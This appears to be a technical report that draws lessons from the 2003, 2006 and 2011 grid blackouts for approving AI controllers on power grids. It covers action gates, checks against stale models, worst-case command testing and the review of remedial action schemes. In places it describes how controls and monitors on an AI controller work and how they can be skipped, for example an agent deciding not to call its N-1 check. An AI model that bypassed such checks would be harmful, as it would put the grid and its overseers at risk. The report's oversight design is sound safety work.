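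By then the smaller 138-kilovolt lines around Akron were failing under the extra load. At 16:05:57 the Sammis-Star line tripped, which cut the 345-kilovolt route into northern Ohio from the east. Lines then tripped across western Ohio and Michigan. With those routes gone, power surged around Lake Erie through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario to reach Detroit and Cleveland. The surge tripped more lines and separated the Northeast from the rest of the interconnection. The separated area had too little generation and broke into islands, several of which lost power. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down.

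The Task Force concluded that FirstEnergy could have averted the blackout by disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, more than a fifth of the area's total, before the Sammis-Star line tripped. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to do this, and its operators did not try to do it manually.

The grid passed the single-failure test at 15:05 only because FirstEnergy's voltage limit was lenient. FirstEnergy accepted voltages as low as 90% of normal, whereas the Task Force judged 95% to be the lowest suitable level for the main lines in that area. If the Perry plant had tripped before 15:05, voltage at important points would have fallen to about 93%, which was within FirstEnergy's limit but below the Task Force's.

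Contingency software also could not have predicted how the lines failed. Harding-Chamberlin tripped at 44% of its emergency rating, Hanna-Juniper at 88% and Star-South Canton at 93%, each because it touched an overgrown tree. Such software assumes that lines can carry power up to their ratings and that they fail independently, but these lines failed below their ratings and from a shared cause, poor tree trimming.

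### Approving an action on a stale model

If MISO had used an action gate that day and an AI had asked at 15:15 to open another line near Cleveland for maintenance, the gate would have had to rely on the contingency analysis from 13:07, which modeled Eastlake 5 as still running and Harding-Chamberlin as still in service. The gate could have simulated every contingency correctly and still approved an action that the real grid could not withstand. The single-failure rule does not protect the grid when the model is two hours old and the people or software relying on it have not been told.

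A gate should therefore record when its model last matched the measurements, and refuse to approve anything if that was too long ago. An age limit would have caught MISO's idle estimator but missed the fault in MISO's other tool, which was running as usual with a line wrongly marked as in service. To catch that fault, the gate has to compare the flows in its model with measured flows and stop if they don't match. MISO's estimator did reveal such a mismatch, but people took a long time to trace the cause. Deliberately corrupted data is even harder to catch, because the false measurements may agree with one another.

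Refusing every action can also do harm. Cleveland needed a large, quick disconnection of customers that afternoon, and a gate that blocked every action because it had no model would have blocked that too. Operators could agree in advance on a few emergency actions that people may order without the gate.

FirstEnergy's computer staff checked that their programs were running, which was little evidence that the alarms worked. After repairing a gate, engineers should test it with a proposal it should reject. They should also tell the operators when the gate goes down and when it comes back.

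The alarm failure also supports testing a controller's failure together with the loss of a line. Losing the alarms did not change the flows on the grid, so a study that removed only the software would have shown no problem.

### From voluntary policy to law

In 2003 NERC was a voluntary body that relied on peer pressure and its members' shared interest in a working grid. It found seven violations of its policies leading up to the blackout, including FirstEnergy's failure to return to a safe state within 30 minutes and MISO's use of out-of-date data, but it could not penalise anyone for them. The Task Force's first recommendation was to make standards mandatory, with penalties for violations, and Congress passed the necessary law in 2005. FERC (2007) then approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC had initially submitted.

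NERC's *TOP-001-6* now contains the main operating duties for the companies that run transmission grids. They must make a "real-time assessment" at least once every 30 minutes. *Real-time Assessments* (Calhoun and Thiry, 2021) defines this as an evaluation of conditions both as they are and as they would be after a contingency. The assessment must account for lines and generators that are out of service and for any known fault in a remedial action scheme. NERC's *IRO-008-3* requires reliability coordinators to make the same assessment at the same interval, and to notify the affected grid operators when it shows that a limit is or could be exceeded.

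A half-hourly check might not have caught the problem in 2003. An operator who checked at 15:04 would have found the grid secure and could have waited until 15:34 to check again, but Hanna-Juniper tripped at 15:32. The California operator's two-minute cycle would have produced a warning within a few minutes of the loss of Harding-Chamberlin.

The deadline for making the grid secure again has become more complicated since 2003. NERC's *System Operating Limit Definition and Exceedance Clarification* describes a system operating limit as any equipment rating, voltage limit or stability limit that operators use to judge the grid before and after a contingency. When an operator finds that the grid exceeds one of these limits, *TOP-001-6* requires the operator to start its plan for correcting the problem, but does not specify how many minutes the correction may take. PJM's 30-minute deadline comes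 from its own operating rules.

A firm deadline applies to a smaller group, the interconnection reliability operating limits, whose violation could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation or a cascade. Each has a maximum time for which the grid may exceed it, which NERC's glossary caps at 30 minutes. Reliability coordinators decide which limits belong to this group. *ERO Enterprise Joint IROL Activity Report Evaluates Revised Methods for Establishing IROLs*, from MRO, the body that oversees compliance in the middle of the continent, describes a review that found wide variations in their methods and identified the lack of clarity as a reliability risk. The same overload could therefore carry a firm deadline in one region but not in another. An operator who sets rules for an AI would do better to write down a deadline for every limit.

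Several newer requirements respond directly to the events of 2003. Under *TOP-001-6*, a grid operator must tell its reliability coordinator about any unplanned loss of monitoring or analysis tools lasting 30 minutes or more. Control-room staff must have the authority to approve planned maintenance on those tools, so nobody should now switch off an estimator's trigger without their agreement. Operators must also test their backup data links every 90 days. Every grid operator must now follow PJM's practice of using the lower limit when two limits are in dispute.

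If the reporting duty had existed in 2003, FirstEnergy would have had to report the loss of its alarms by about 14:44, some twenty minutes before the Harding-Chamberlin line tripped. But its operators could not report a failure they had not noticed. The standard TOP-010-1 addresses this problem by requiring a separate monitor that warns staff when the alarm software fails. NERC's petition asking FERC to approve the standard listed a report on the 2003 blackout among the studies behind it. An AI that watches or acts on the grid needs a similar monitor, running on separate software.

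Operators must keep making assessments even when their tools fail, and NERC has published guidance with examples covering the loss of contingency software and of the whole control-room computer system. Some operators rely on the coordinator's analysis as a fallback. Calhoun and Thiry, who worked for NERC and one of its regional bodies, ask what happens if the data link between operator and coordinator also fails, and how an operator can be sure that the coordinator is simulating all of the operator's contingencies. If FirstEnergy had turned to its coordinator, MISO, in 2003, it would have found that MISO's analysis was down as well.

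The contingencies that NERC's *FAC-011-4* requires every reliability coordinator to include are all losses of physical equipment: a generator, a transmission circuit, a transformer, a shunt device (equipment such as a capacitor bank that helps control voltage) and one pole of a high-voltage direct-current line. Coordinators do not have to include the failure or wrong operation of control software, but the standard does require them to specify any additional contingencies they want covered. A coordinator could use that provision to cover an AI controller without waiting for a new standard.

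The Federal Power Act set FERC's maximum fine at $1 million a day for each violation, and yearly inflation adjustments have raised it above $1.5 million. NERC grades its requirements by the risk of violating them, and the grade affects the penalty. *TOP-001-6* rates a missed assessment as high risk and a failure to report a broken tool as medium. The medium rating looks too low after the 2003 blackout, because MISO might have watched FirstEnergy's lines more closely if it had known that FirstEnergy's alarms had failed.

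ReliabilityFirst, which checks compliance in a region that includes Ohio, lists TOP-001-6, IRO-008-3 and FAC-011-4 as effective from 1 April 2024 in its *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2024). The letter also lists a standard on managing vegetation near lines, a subject on which NERC had no standard in 2003. The *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) announces new standards for April 2026, but these cover cyber security and planning for extreme temperatures, so they do not replace the operating rules described here.

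### The European guideline

The European counterpart is the system operation guideline, a 2017 European Commission regulation that defines N-1 and the alert state. Despite its name, it is binding law in every member state. It requires transmission operators to run a contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes, twice as often as the North American minimum. At that interval, operators would have run a check by about 15:20 on the afternoon of the Ohio failures, about twelve minutes before Hanna-Juniper tripped.

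The guideline is looser about restoration and sets no fixed time limit. After a disturbance, an operator must return the system to the normal state "as soon as possible". Operators also do not have to meet N-1 during a switching sequence or while they prepare and carry out corrective actions. The switching exception makes sense for a person who opens and closes a few breakers in a planned order, but an AI that switches lines all day could spend much of its time exempt from N-1. An operator would therefore need to limit how long each sequence may last, or have the gate test every intermediate step.

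National regulators enforce these duties, and EU electricity law lets them seek penalties of up to 10% of a transmission operator's annual turnover.

The European rule on failed tools is stricter than the North American one. If an operator loses its tools for monitoring or security analysis for more than 30 minutes, the guideline puts its system in the emergency state, the same category as a grid that has already exceeded its limits. The operator must inform the other European operators if the trouble could spread to neighbouring grids. FirstEnergy's grid would arguably have entered the emergency state by that definition at 14:44, while every flow was still within limits and the grid met N-1. An operator that lets an AI act only through a gate could treat the gate as one of these tools and withdraw the AI's authority as soon as the gate fails.

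## The 2006 European disturbance and an approval that went out of date

On 4 November 2006 the German operator E.ON Netz switched off a power line so that a cruise ship could pass beneath it. Thirty-two minutes later the grid of continental Europe broke into three parts. Unlike the operators in Ohio in 2003, E.ON's staff had working alarms and screens. According to the *Final Report* of the inquiry by UCTE, the association of continental transmission operators, the grid met N-1 until E.ON opened the line and did not meet it immediately afterwards. E.ON had approved this planned action in advance, and an action gate would make the same kind of approval decision.

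### What the operators checked for the original time

The line has two 380-kilovolt circuits between Conneforde and Diele and crosses the river Ems downstream of the Meyerwerft shipyard. E.ON had switched it off to let ships pass 14 times since 1995, according to the *Bericht über die Systemstörung im deutschen und europäischen Verbundsystem* (2007) by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator. In September the shipyard asked for another outage at 01:00 on 5 November.

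E.ON studied the outage using standard planning data, found no violation of N-1, and gave provisional approval on 27 October. It told two neighbouring operators, RWE in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands. Both ran their own N-1 studies and found that their grids would be heavily loaded but secure.

To reduce the load, E.ON and TenneT also agreed to cut the capacity that traders could use between their grids by 350 megawatts (MW) from midnight to 06:00 on 5 November. TenneT later cut another 159 MW on its border with RWE because of the wind forecast. Since nobody could know the actual flows nine days ahead, E.ON made its final approval depend on a further analysis just before switching.

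### A new time without a new calculation

At about noon on 3 November the shipyard asked to bring the outage forward three hours, to 22:00 on 4 November. E.ON agreed. Its staff expected higher demand and less wind at the earlier time, which would reduce the flow from east to west. This was a reasonable guess, but the Bundesnetzagentur found that E.ON had not tested it with an N-1 calculation or simulation.

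Operators could not reschedule the cut in trading capacity to match the outage's new time. The auction rules barred reductions after 08:00 on the day before, and the shipyard had called four hours after that deadline. E.ON told RWE and TenneT about the new time only at around 19:00 on 4 November. The forecast file it had sent to other European operators the previous evening still showed the line in service. TenneT adjusted a transformer to relieve one line on its border, but no other measure made up for the lost 509 MW cut in trading capacity.

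At 21:29 E.ON ran a base-case simulation of the current grid with the double line removed and found every flow within limits. Its staff did not run an N-1 study, but assumed from experience that the grid would pass. RWE did run an N-1 study with the double line out and again found its own grid secure. Both neighbours agreed to the outage, and E.ON opened the two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39.

UCTE later simulated the grid at that moment. It found that if either of two other E.ON lines had failed, the line from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf, which joins E.ON's grid to RWE's, would have carried enough current to trip at once. RWE could not find this problem because its study did not simulate failures inside E.ON's grid, and no UCTE rule specified how far into a neighbour's grid a study should reach. RWE's answer was correct for its own grid, which stayed secure even after that line tripped.

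E.ON's control room could run the N-1 calculation only by hand. Staff chose one element to remove and another to examine. Other German operators generally had software that ran the whole check every 15 minutes. E.ON attributed the disturbance largely to human error. The Bundesnetzagentur considered this too one-sided because E.ON's system left staff to decide whether to run the calculation at all. An AI agent that decides when to call its N-1 tool can also skip the check.

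### Two limits on one line

The first warnings, from the two lines whose failure UCTE later simulated, arrived within a minute of the switching. E.ON's internal rules allowed a temporary overload of 25%, so its staff saw no need to act. At 21:41 the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line was carrying about 1,780 amperes, and RWE pointed out to them that its safety limit on the line was about 1,800.

The two companies had set different limits at the two ends of this line. All values are in amperes.

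| | E.ON's end (Landesbergen) | RWE's end (Wehrendorf) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous capacity of the line | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Alarm | 2,000 | 1,795 |
| Highest current the operator accepts | 2,550 for up to an hour | 1,995 |
| Relay trips the line | 3,000 | 2,100 |

A line stops carrying power when either end opens, so this one would trip at 2,100 amperes whatever E.ON's settings were. Under E.ON's rule, an operator could have planned to run it at 2,550 amperes for an hour. RWE had sent E.ON its settings in writing in September 2003, but E.ON said its dispatchers did not know them. The Bundesnetzagentur could not explain why information the company held was not available in time for the decision.

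PJM's practice of using the lower of two disputed limits would have solved this, provided that both numbers were in E.ON's software. Without RWE's number, E.ON could have misjudged this line even with a full N-1 calculation, because a predicted 2,200 amperes would have looked like a tolerable overload. However, UCTE's simulations showed some other E.ON lines exceeding their alarm level by more than 25% after a single failure, which broke E.ON's own rule. The calculation would therefore probably have blocked the outage that evening despite the wrong limit, but it might not have if power flows had been slightly lower.

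UCTE had a snapshot of the whole continental grid, whereas E.ON's software used simplified models of its neighbours' grids, so the result might have been less clear in the control room. However, the Bundesnetzagentur also concluded that an N-1 calculation would have shown E.ON's grid to be insecure.

### A remedy nobody had simulated

Flows on the European grid commonly shift around the hour, as generators and traders move to new schedules. Between 22:02 and 22:10, the flow on the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line rose by about 130 MW. UCTE attributes about 70 MW of this to a change in the exchange between Germany and the Netherlands, and about 30 MW to generators in E.ON's area that raised their output. E.ON described the change as sudden and unforeseeable. *The lessons to be learned from the large disturbance* (2007), by the European energy regulators' group ERGEG, found no support for this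 claim in the data, and UCTE called such variation normal for the time of day.

By 22:07 the current had passed RWE's alarm level, and RWE phoned to ask for urgent action. E.ON's staff decided to couple two normally separate busbars (heavy conductors to which several lines connect) at the Landesbergen substation. They expected this to take about 80 amperes off the overloaded line, because extra connections usually spread power more evenly. They did not simulate the step or consult RWE again.

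The operators closed the coupling at 22:10:11. According to UCTE's later simulation, closing it raised the current on the overloaded line by 67 amperes, because it gave power on the other busbar a new route to that line. RWE's relay tripped the line two seconds after the coupling was closed.

UCTE lists the current at the trip as 2,120 amperes. Without the 67 amperes added by the coupling, it would have been about 2,050, just below the relay's setting, and the line might have stayed in service a little longer. If the step had worked as E.ON expected, the current would have fallen to about 1,970 amperes, still well above RWE's alarm level. UCTE does not count the coupling as a cause of the disturbance, because the grid was already insecure. That is fair, but the coupling still set off the collapse at that moment.

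Lines then tripped southwards through Germany, Austria, Croatia and Hungary. By 22:10:29 the grid had split into three areas. The western area, from Portugal to part of Germany, was about 9,000 MW short of generation, and its frequency fell from 50 to about 49 cycles a second. Generators producing 10,900 MW tripped there, many of them small wind or combined heat and power plants, so load shedding reached about 17,000 MW. The north-eastern area had too much generation, and its frequency rose to about 51.4 cycles a second. The south-eastern area was short by only about 800 MW.

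UCTE reports that more than 15 million households lost power, whereas the Bundesnetzagentur reports that a similar number of people did. Operators rejoined the three areas within 40 minutes and restored normal conditions in under two hours. The continental grid split again on 8 January 2021, with no major effect on customers, according to ACER's *Continental Europe electricity system separation incident 8 January 2021* (2021).

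### What an approval has to state

E.ON's provisional approval was reasonable for the night it covered, but a usable approval would also have made clear that it did not cover the night before.

The approval record should begin with the state of the grid that the study assumed, including anything other people have promised to do. In this case, that included the lines out for maintenance, the forecasts of wind and demand, and the cut in trading capacity. UCTE estimated that a change of 340 MW in the exchange between Germany and the Netherlands changed the flow on the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line by about 70 MW. At that ratio, and assuming traders would otherwise have used all the capacity, the missing 509 MW reduction would have lowered the flow by about 105 MW, or roughly 170 amperes. The line would then have carried about 1,880 amperes just before the coupling, which is still above RWE's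 alarm level but much further from a trip. A gate that recorded the capacity cut as an assumption could have rejected the new time as soon as the shipyard asked for it.

An approval also needs to limit how late the operator may act on it and how long the grid may stay in the resulting state. Opening the line took about a minute, but these outages last two to four hours, so a check at 21:30 also had to cover the change of schedules at 22:00. At 21:41 another line, still in service, was 15 amperes below RWE's alarm level, and the ordinary shift in flows around 22:00 added about 200 amperes.

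The final check must be specific. E.ON had required a "further analysis" before switching, and its staff could argue that the simulation at 21:29 met that condition. If the approval had required an N-1 calculation with the double line out, and the software had blocked the switching without one, staff could not have substituted the base-case check.

The check should run again after the action, before anyone takes a step that makes the action hard to undo. E.ON received its first warnings at 21:39 and gave the ship clearance at 21:42. In those three minutes it could have reconnected the line without endangering the ship. ERGEG thought there was time to reconnect it even later, but by then E.ON would have had to make sure the ship was clear.

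For each limit that belongs to a neighbour, the approval should record the value, who supplied it and when. It should also record what the neighbour's consent covers. RWE's agreement covered the security of its own grid but not failures on E.ON's. ERGEG recommended that operators jointly agree the alarm and trip settings on shared lines, and UCTE recommended that they simulate failures outside their own areas. Neighbours that each have an action gate would also need to share a ledger of approved actions, like the one for the three-bus grid.

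Every follow-up action needs its own check, because the first approval covers only the first action. But once the grid fails N-1, a strict gate would block even a helpful step if the grid would still fail N-1 afterwards. A better gate would compare the grid with and without the proposed step, and allow the step if it reduces the worst overloads without creating new ones. That test would have blocked the busbar coupling. It could have allowed a change in power station output that lowered the flow, even if that change alone did not restore N-1.

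### Whether these checks would take too long

The times in the reports suggest that E.ON had time to renew the approval for the outage itself, even if a grid operator cannot stop to do so whenever something changes. Nearly 34 hours passed between the shipyard's call and the switching. RWE completed an N-1 study of the outage and gave its consent shortly before the line opened. E.ON's one-at-a-time tool would have been slower, which is a reason to replace it.

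Coordination takes longer than calculation, and software could not have reopened the trading deadline after it passed at 08:00. But E.ON could have refused the new time and kept the original departure time, which was three hours later. ERGEG concluded that postponing the ship's passage would have prevented the disturbance.

E.ON also had time after the switching to change the output of power stations. This took at least 15 minutes to arrange, and 28 minutes passed between the first warnings and the moment the current exceeded RWE's alarm level. E.ON had used this remedy several times before in similar conditions. But German law and E.ON's procedures required operators to try switching, which cost nothing, before paying power stations to change their output. An AI told to minimise cost would have the same reason to try switching first.

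The objection is stronger for the three minutes between 22:07 and the coupling. A full N-1 study might have taken longer than that with the tools of 2006. But a simulation of the coupling alone would have shown that the current would rise, and E.ON's software had made the same kind of calculation for the double line at 21:29. E.ON could also have tested its likely remedies before opening the line, as UCTE later recommended. Those results would also have gone out of date, but they would probably still have shown that the coupling made matters worse.

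The grid split about 15 seconds after the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line tripped. That is too little time for an operator to consult a neighbouring operator, or for an approval gate to finish a two-minute calculation, so any automatic scheme or AI meant to act within those seconds needs approval in advance.

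## The 2011 Southwest blackout and the approval of automatic schemes

Grid operators already use automatic schemes that act faster than a person can. On 8 September 2011, two of them helped turn the loss of a single 500-kilovolt line into a blackout for about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Baja California, Mexico. The inquiry by FERC and NERC (2012) found that nobody had properly studied how these schemes would affect the wider grid. North America now has a mandatory standard, PRC-012-2, for approving such schemes in advance. It is the nearest existing model for testing an AI controller, because it requires checking what happens to the grid when the scheme itself goes wrong.

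### Eleven minutes

The line ran west from Hassayampa to North Gila in Arizona and was carrying 1,391 megawatts (MW), much of it bound for San Diego. It tripped at 15:27:39, after a technician lost his place in a switching sequence at North Gila. The same line had tripped in July without causing a blackout, but this time the grid did not meet N-1.

Some of the power moved onto the lower-voltage network of the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a utility between Arizona and San Diego. The load on two of IID's transformers jumped to 130% of their normal rating. Their emergency rating was 110%, and IID had set their relays to trip at about 127%, so both tripped within 40 seconds. IID's plan for losing them was to start gas turbines, which take about ten minutes to reach full output. The next transformer tripped after four minutes, and it lasted that long only because its relay was set to 207%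 instead of the intended 120%.

The utilities had not foreseen this because their studies covered little of their neighbours' grids and often left out equipment below 100 kilovolts. IID's operators could see only one or two buses beyond their own border and did not know that the Arizona line had tripped.

San Diego's other supply route was a group of five 230-kilovolt lines running south from the San Onofre nuclear plant. The flow on them rose immediately from 1,293 to 2,362 MW and kept rising as more of IID's equipment tripped. The California operator called on extra generators to bring the route back under its limit of 2,500 MW, and believed it had 30 minutes to do so. But a separation scheme at San Onofre, whose threshold no operator was monitoring, would open all five lines in less than half a minute if their combined current stayed well above 8,000 amperes, or about 3,100 MW.

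### Two schemes that acted as set

At 15:37:55 another line tripped, leaving southern IID with a single connection, the S Line to San Diego's grid. Power for IID now also flowed through the San Onofre lines, raising their current to 8,400 amperes.

The S Line had its own remedial action scheme. If the flow towards IID passed 269 MW, the scheme tripped generators in Mexico that supplied the line, and if the flow passed 289 MW, it tripped the line as well. About three seconds after IID lost its other connection, the scheme tripped 432 MW of generation. San Diego had been relying on those generators too, so it drew even more power through San Onofre. Four seconds later the scheme tripped the S Line, which removed IID's demand but did not bring the current below 8,000 amperes.

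The investigators also simulated what would have happened if the scheme had tripped only the line. In the table, that result is simulated and the others come from the event.

| What the S Line scheme had done | Current on the San Onofre lines (amperes) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 8,400 |
| Tripped the generators | 9,500 |
| Tripped the generators and the line | 8,700 |
| Tripped only the line | 7,730 |

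At 15:38:21 the separation scheme opened the five lines. San Diego, Baja California and the Yuma area of Arizona became an island with far too little generation. Automatic load shedding disconnected as much as 75% of San Diego's demand within 1.3 seconds, but generators tripped too, and the island collapsed. Both San Onofre reactors shut down even though they were still connected to the intact grid to the north.

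FERC and NERC mainly blamed poor planning and operators' limited view of the grid. IID would have lost power whatever the S Line scheme did. But IID had only about 146,000 of the 2.7 million customers who lost power, and in the simulation San Diego and Yuma would probably have kept power if the scheme had tripped only the line.

IID designed the S Line scheme to protect a transformer at its El Centro substation from overload, but the transformer was at 38% of its normal rating when the scheme acted. The scheme measured the flow on the line, not the load on the transformer, and IID had since added another transformer, which gave the power a second path. IID had not studied whether the scheme's settings fitted with its own relays.

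Southern California Edison, which owned the San Onofre scheme, had done no coordination study. It classed the scheme as a "safety net" against extreme events. Regional guidelines required a review of a safety net only if its unintended operation would cause a cascade or violate other performance standards, so the owner had to know much of what a review would find before it could tell whether one was required. The scheme had never operated before the day of the blackout.

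Both schemes acted when the current or flow passed the level their owners had chosen. Neither had a broken part, so a review that looked only for faulty components would have missed the danger.

### The standard that followed

In 2011 the mandatory rules for these schemes mostly concerned keeping records and reporting wrong operations. NERC had also proposed standards for reviewing the schemes, but they left each region to write its own procedures, and in 2007 FERC had declined to approve them without seeing those procedures. FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017) approved their replacement, PRC-012-2, which took effect in January 2021. Henneberg and Erwin, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, counted 552 of these schemes in North America, just over half of them in the West.

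The standard was still in force in August 2026, and Coyne (2026), in *Standards Update*, listed no revision of it among the projects NERC had posted. NERC has postponed the ten-year reviews of its standards until it finishes reforming how it develops them. But new definitions now also require compliance from owners of smaller plants that connect through inverters, such as solar farms and batteries (Federal Register, 2025). These plants must have a combined capacity of at least 20 megavolt-amperes and connect at 60 kilovolts or more. An AI could easily control such plants.

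NERC wrote PRC-012-2 with relays and programmable logic controllers in mind. The rest of this section applies its clauses to AI, which is this report's interpretation and not NERC's.

The standard covers schemes that detect "predetermined System conditions" and automatically take corrective action, so some AI controllers might fall outside it. A neural network that disconnects customers when a named line overloads would probably qualify. Cassiadoro and colleagues mention a research project on emergency control by reinforcement learning. Such a controller might also qualify if its designers fixed the triggering conditions in advance. But an AI that reschedules generators all day to save money does not act in response to a predetermined condition, so an operator who wanted the standard's safeguards for it would have to apply them voluntarily.

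### Review before service

Before a new scheme goes into service, its owner must send the reliability coordinator a description of the contingencies the scheme responds to and the actions it takes, along with supporting studies. The standard in NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* also requires the owner to explain the detection logic and settings and to show that the scheme does not interfere with other schemes.

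The coordinator has four full calendar months to review the proposal, unless it and the owner agree on a different schedule. It follows a checklist but may ask for anything else that bears on reliability. If it finds a problem, the scheme may not go into service until the owner resolves the problem to the coordinator's satisfaction. NERC gave this job to the coordinator because it sees the widest area and is less likely than the other parties to have a stake in the scheme.

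The S Line scheme's logic can be stated in one sentence, but a neural network's logic is a file of numbers that a reviewer cannot usefully read. The owner of a learned controller would instead have to list the measurements it receives, the equipment it can adjust and by how much, and the grid conditions its training and testing covered, all of which a reviewer can check. The owner should also provide a working copy so that the coordinator can run it on cases the owner has not seen.

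The check for interactions with other schemes is the part of the review most likely to have prevented the 2011 blackout. A study of the S Line scheme that included San Onofre could have shown the current exceeding 8,000 amperes. This kind of study is harder when both schemes use learned controllers, because each may respond to the other's last action. The coordinator would need to simulate both controllers together, which it can do only if both owners supply copies.

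Even a diligent review might have underestimated what would follow the separation. After the blackout, San Diego's utility simulated its load shedding with the usual regional models, and in the simulation the island survived. The investigators could closely reproduce the collapse only after they added details from the event, including generators that had tripped. A coordinator who relied on the same models in 2010 could have approved the San Onofre scheme in good faith.

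### The test of wrong operation

PRC-012-2 covers the case where a part inside the scheme malfunctions and the scheme acts when it should not. The grid must then remain stable and not cascade, all equipment must stay within its ratings, and voltages must stay within post-contingency limits, including during the first moments of the disturbance. The standard therefore puts the controller's wrong operation on the contingency list, as the test of the controller requires.

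However, the clause covers only a wrong operation that one malfunctioning component could cause. An owner can satisfy it by making such an operation impossible, for instance by requiring matching signals from two of three relays before the scheme acts. The coordinator still has to identify what a wrong operation would do, but the grid does not have to withstand one.

That allowance is sensible for relays, where the usual fault is a single broken relay, but too generous for a learned controller, which can send a harmful command even when all its parts work. Under the literal wording, an owner could run three copies of the same neural network, which would all make the same mistake, and never have to show that the grid would survive the worst command they could send.

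An earlier version of the rule would have suited AI better. As Henneberg and Erwin quote it, the rule required the grid to withstand the inadvertent operation of a scheme and did not mention a single component. An operator approving an AI could use that wording.

The coordinator could also reach the same result without a change of wording, because NERC lets it decide what counts as a component. For an ordinary scheme, components might include sensors, communication channels, batteries and logic processors. For a learned controller, a narrow list might go no further than the server, and when a server fails, the commands usually stop. If the coordinator instead names the trained network as a component, a malfunction can mean any command the network is able to send. All copies of that network should count as one component. The same goes for other software between the measurements and the equipment.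 For example, a program that converts units can turn a correct command for 10 MW into one for 100 MW.

### The worst command

A conventional scheme has few possible actions, so engineers can simulate them all. NERC observes that the worst wrong operation is often the one in which every programmed action occurs at once, but a partial operation can be worse. In 2011, tripping the generators alone raised the San Onofre current to 9,500 amperes, while tripping both the generators and the line left it at 8,700.

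A controller that can set each of many batteries to any output has no short list of actions. For line flows, the simplified DC model still gives the worst case directly, because each battery adds or removes a fixed share of its output on any given line. The calculation assumes the worst about every battery separately:

worst flow = flow with no change + sum of (size of each battery's share × its largest possible change)

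Suppose a line with a 160 MW limit would carry 120 MW after the loss of its neighbour. An AI controls three idle batteries, each of which can charge or discharge at 50 MW. For each megawatt they discharge, the first two add 0.4 and 0.3 MW to the line, and the third removes 0.2 MW. If all three discharge fully, the line carries 120 + 20 + 15 − 10 = 145 MW, which is safe. But if the first two discharge while the third charges, it carries 120 + 20 + 15 + 10 = 165 MW, which exceeds the limit. Someone who tested only the cases where all three batteries discharge or all three charge would have approved the controller.

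The sum must be repeated for each line, direction of flow and contingency, but it doesn't require a search through combinations of battery settings. It works as well for a thousand batteries as for three.

Switching is much harder to cover. Twenty circuit breakers have 1,048,576 combinations of open and closed, and opening a line changes the shares that the formula relies on. The order of the commands may also matter. The practical answer is to let the AI operate only a few breakers, or to have separate equipment block any switching step not on an approved list.

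A controller that switches its batteries between charging and discharging every few seconds might also make generators oscillate against one another, even if each setting is harmless when held steady. The test of wrong operation requires the grid to remain stable, so the study would have to include repeated commands. A limit on how fast the batteries may change output would simplify the study, provided that the AI cannot alter the limit.

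One objection is that assuming the worst possible command is too harsh, because an AI with authority over a lot of equipment would nearly always fail the test, even if it had performed well for years. The owner can limit when large commands take effect by adding an independent condition. For example, a relay could allow the batteries to make large changes only when it detects that a particular line has tripped. The worst command with the line in service would then be small. The full command would still need testing with the line out, because the relay would allow it then.

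### The test of failure to act

A scheme can also do harm by failing to act. Under PRC-012-2, the failure of a single component in the scheme must not stop the grid from meeting the performance requirements for the event the scheme is meant to handle. Those requirements come from NERC's planning standard, TPL-001-4, or its successor. Coyne lists a sixth version of that standard in final ballot in July 2026, so the required performance can change without an edit to PRC-012-2.

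NERC allows alternatives to duplicate equipment, such as arming more load than the scheme needs. If 100 MW must be disconnected, the scheme can command five blocks of 25 MW, so that four are enough if any one fails to disconnect. This makes the test of wrong operation harder to pass, because a false command disconnects 125 MW. Two controllers that can each act alone involve a similar trade-off, because they are less likely to miss an emergency but more likely to act when there isn't one.

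If the trained network counts as a component, something else must be able to do its job when it fails. Extra blocks of load don't help if the network fails to detect the emergency, because it then sends no command to any of them. NERC mentions automatic backup schemes as one option. For an AI, the backup could be a simple relay that disconnects customers, as on the three-bus grid. If the relay waited a set time before acting, the AI could still handle most events with less disruption by using batteries first.

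A scheme needs no such backup if it exists only to soften an extreme event for which the planning standard sets no performance requirement, because its failure leaves the grid no worse off than it would be without the scheme. The grid must still meet the standard if the scheme operates when it should not. An AI could take on this role early, as long as operators do not later rely on it to run the grid closer to its limits.

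### The limited-impact class

The standard requires less of a scheme whose wrong operation or failure could not cause or contribute to a cascade, instability, voltage collapse or similar trouble. The coordinator may designate such a scheme "limited impact", which exempts it from the two single-component tests. NERC's example is a scheme that disconnects some load or generation to relieve one line. The owner has to show that the grid could withstand losing that load or generation unnecessarily, and that if the scheme failed, the overload would affect only a contained area.

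This class would suit a first AI controller. An AI controlling 10 MW of batteries on a strong grid should qualify easily, and the owner would have a reason to keep the AI's authority small. Several such controllers could still cause trouble if they made errors at the same time, so the coordinator should assess the combined effect of those that share software or respond to the same measurements.

The exemption leaves a gap at the local level. FERC said that limited-impact schemes must still meet the planning standard, but NERC told FERC in its comments that planners applying that standard assume all schemes operate correctly. A limited-impact AI might therefore fail and overload a local line without breaking either set of rules. That may be acceptable for a relay with a long record, but for an AI, the operator could keep the component tests in place for the first few years.

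NERC also carried some older classifications into the new class. In the West, the older category depended on what would happen if a scheme failed to operate, and its criteria did not mention a scheme operating incorrectly. Later evaluations have to check for both problems.

### Checks after approval

The planning coordinator, which coordinates long-term grid plans for an area, must re-evaluate every scheme at least once every five years. It repeats the tests of wrong operation and failure, except for limited-impact schemes, and checks again for interactions. The first evaluations of existing schemes were due by 1 January 2026. Five years is long enough for the grid to outgrow a scheme, as IID's did when it added a transformer at El Centro. Changes to the grid can also give a learned controller measurements unlike those in its training data, so its approval should lapse when someone adds or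 retires major equipment nearby, even if the next five-year evaluation is not yet due.

Owners must also run a functional test at least every six years, or every twelve for limited-impact schemes. Engineers feed the scheme known conditions and check that it takes the right action in the expected time. They may test it in segments, and a correct operation in a real event counts as a test of the segments that operated. This works for fixed logic, which responds the same way each time the same condition occurs. A neural network's correct response to one overload is weaker evidence of how it will respond to a slightly different one. Formal proofs can cover some of the cases in between, but only for certain networks and properties.

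An AI's functional test should therefore use a large library of cases, including recordings of real disturbances. The 2011 event would be a good one to include because instruments across the western grid recorded it at 30 measurements a second, and the investigators' simulation matched those records closely up to the moment of separation. The owner should run the library far more often than every six years, which is easy because the test can use a copy of the controller that isn't connected to the grid.

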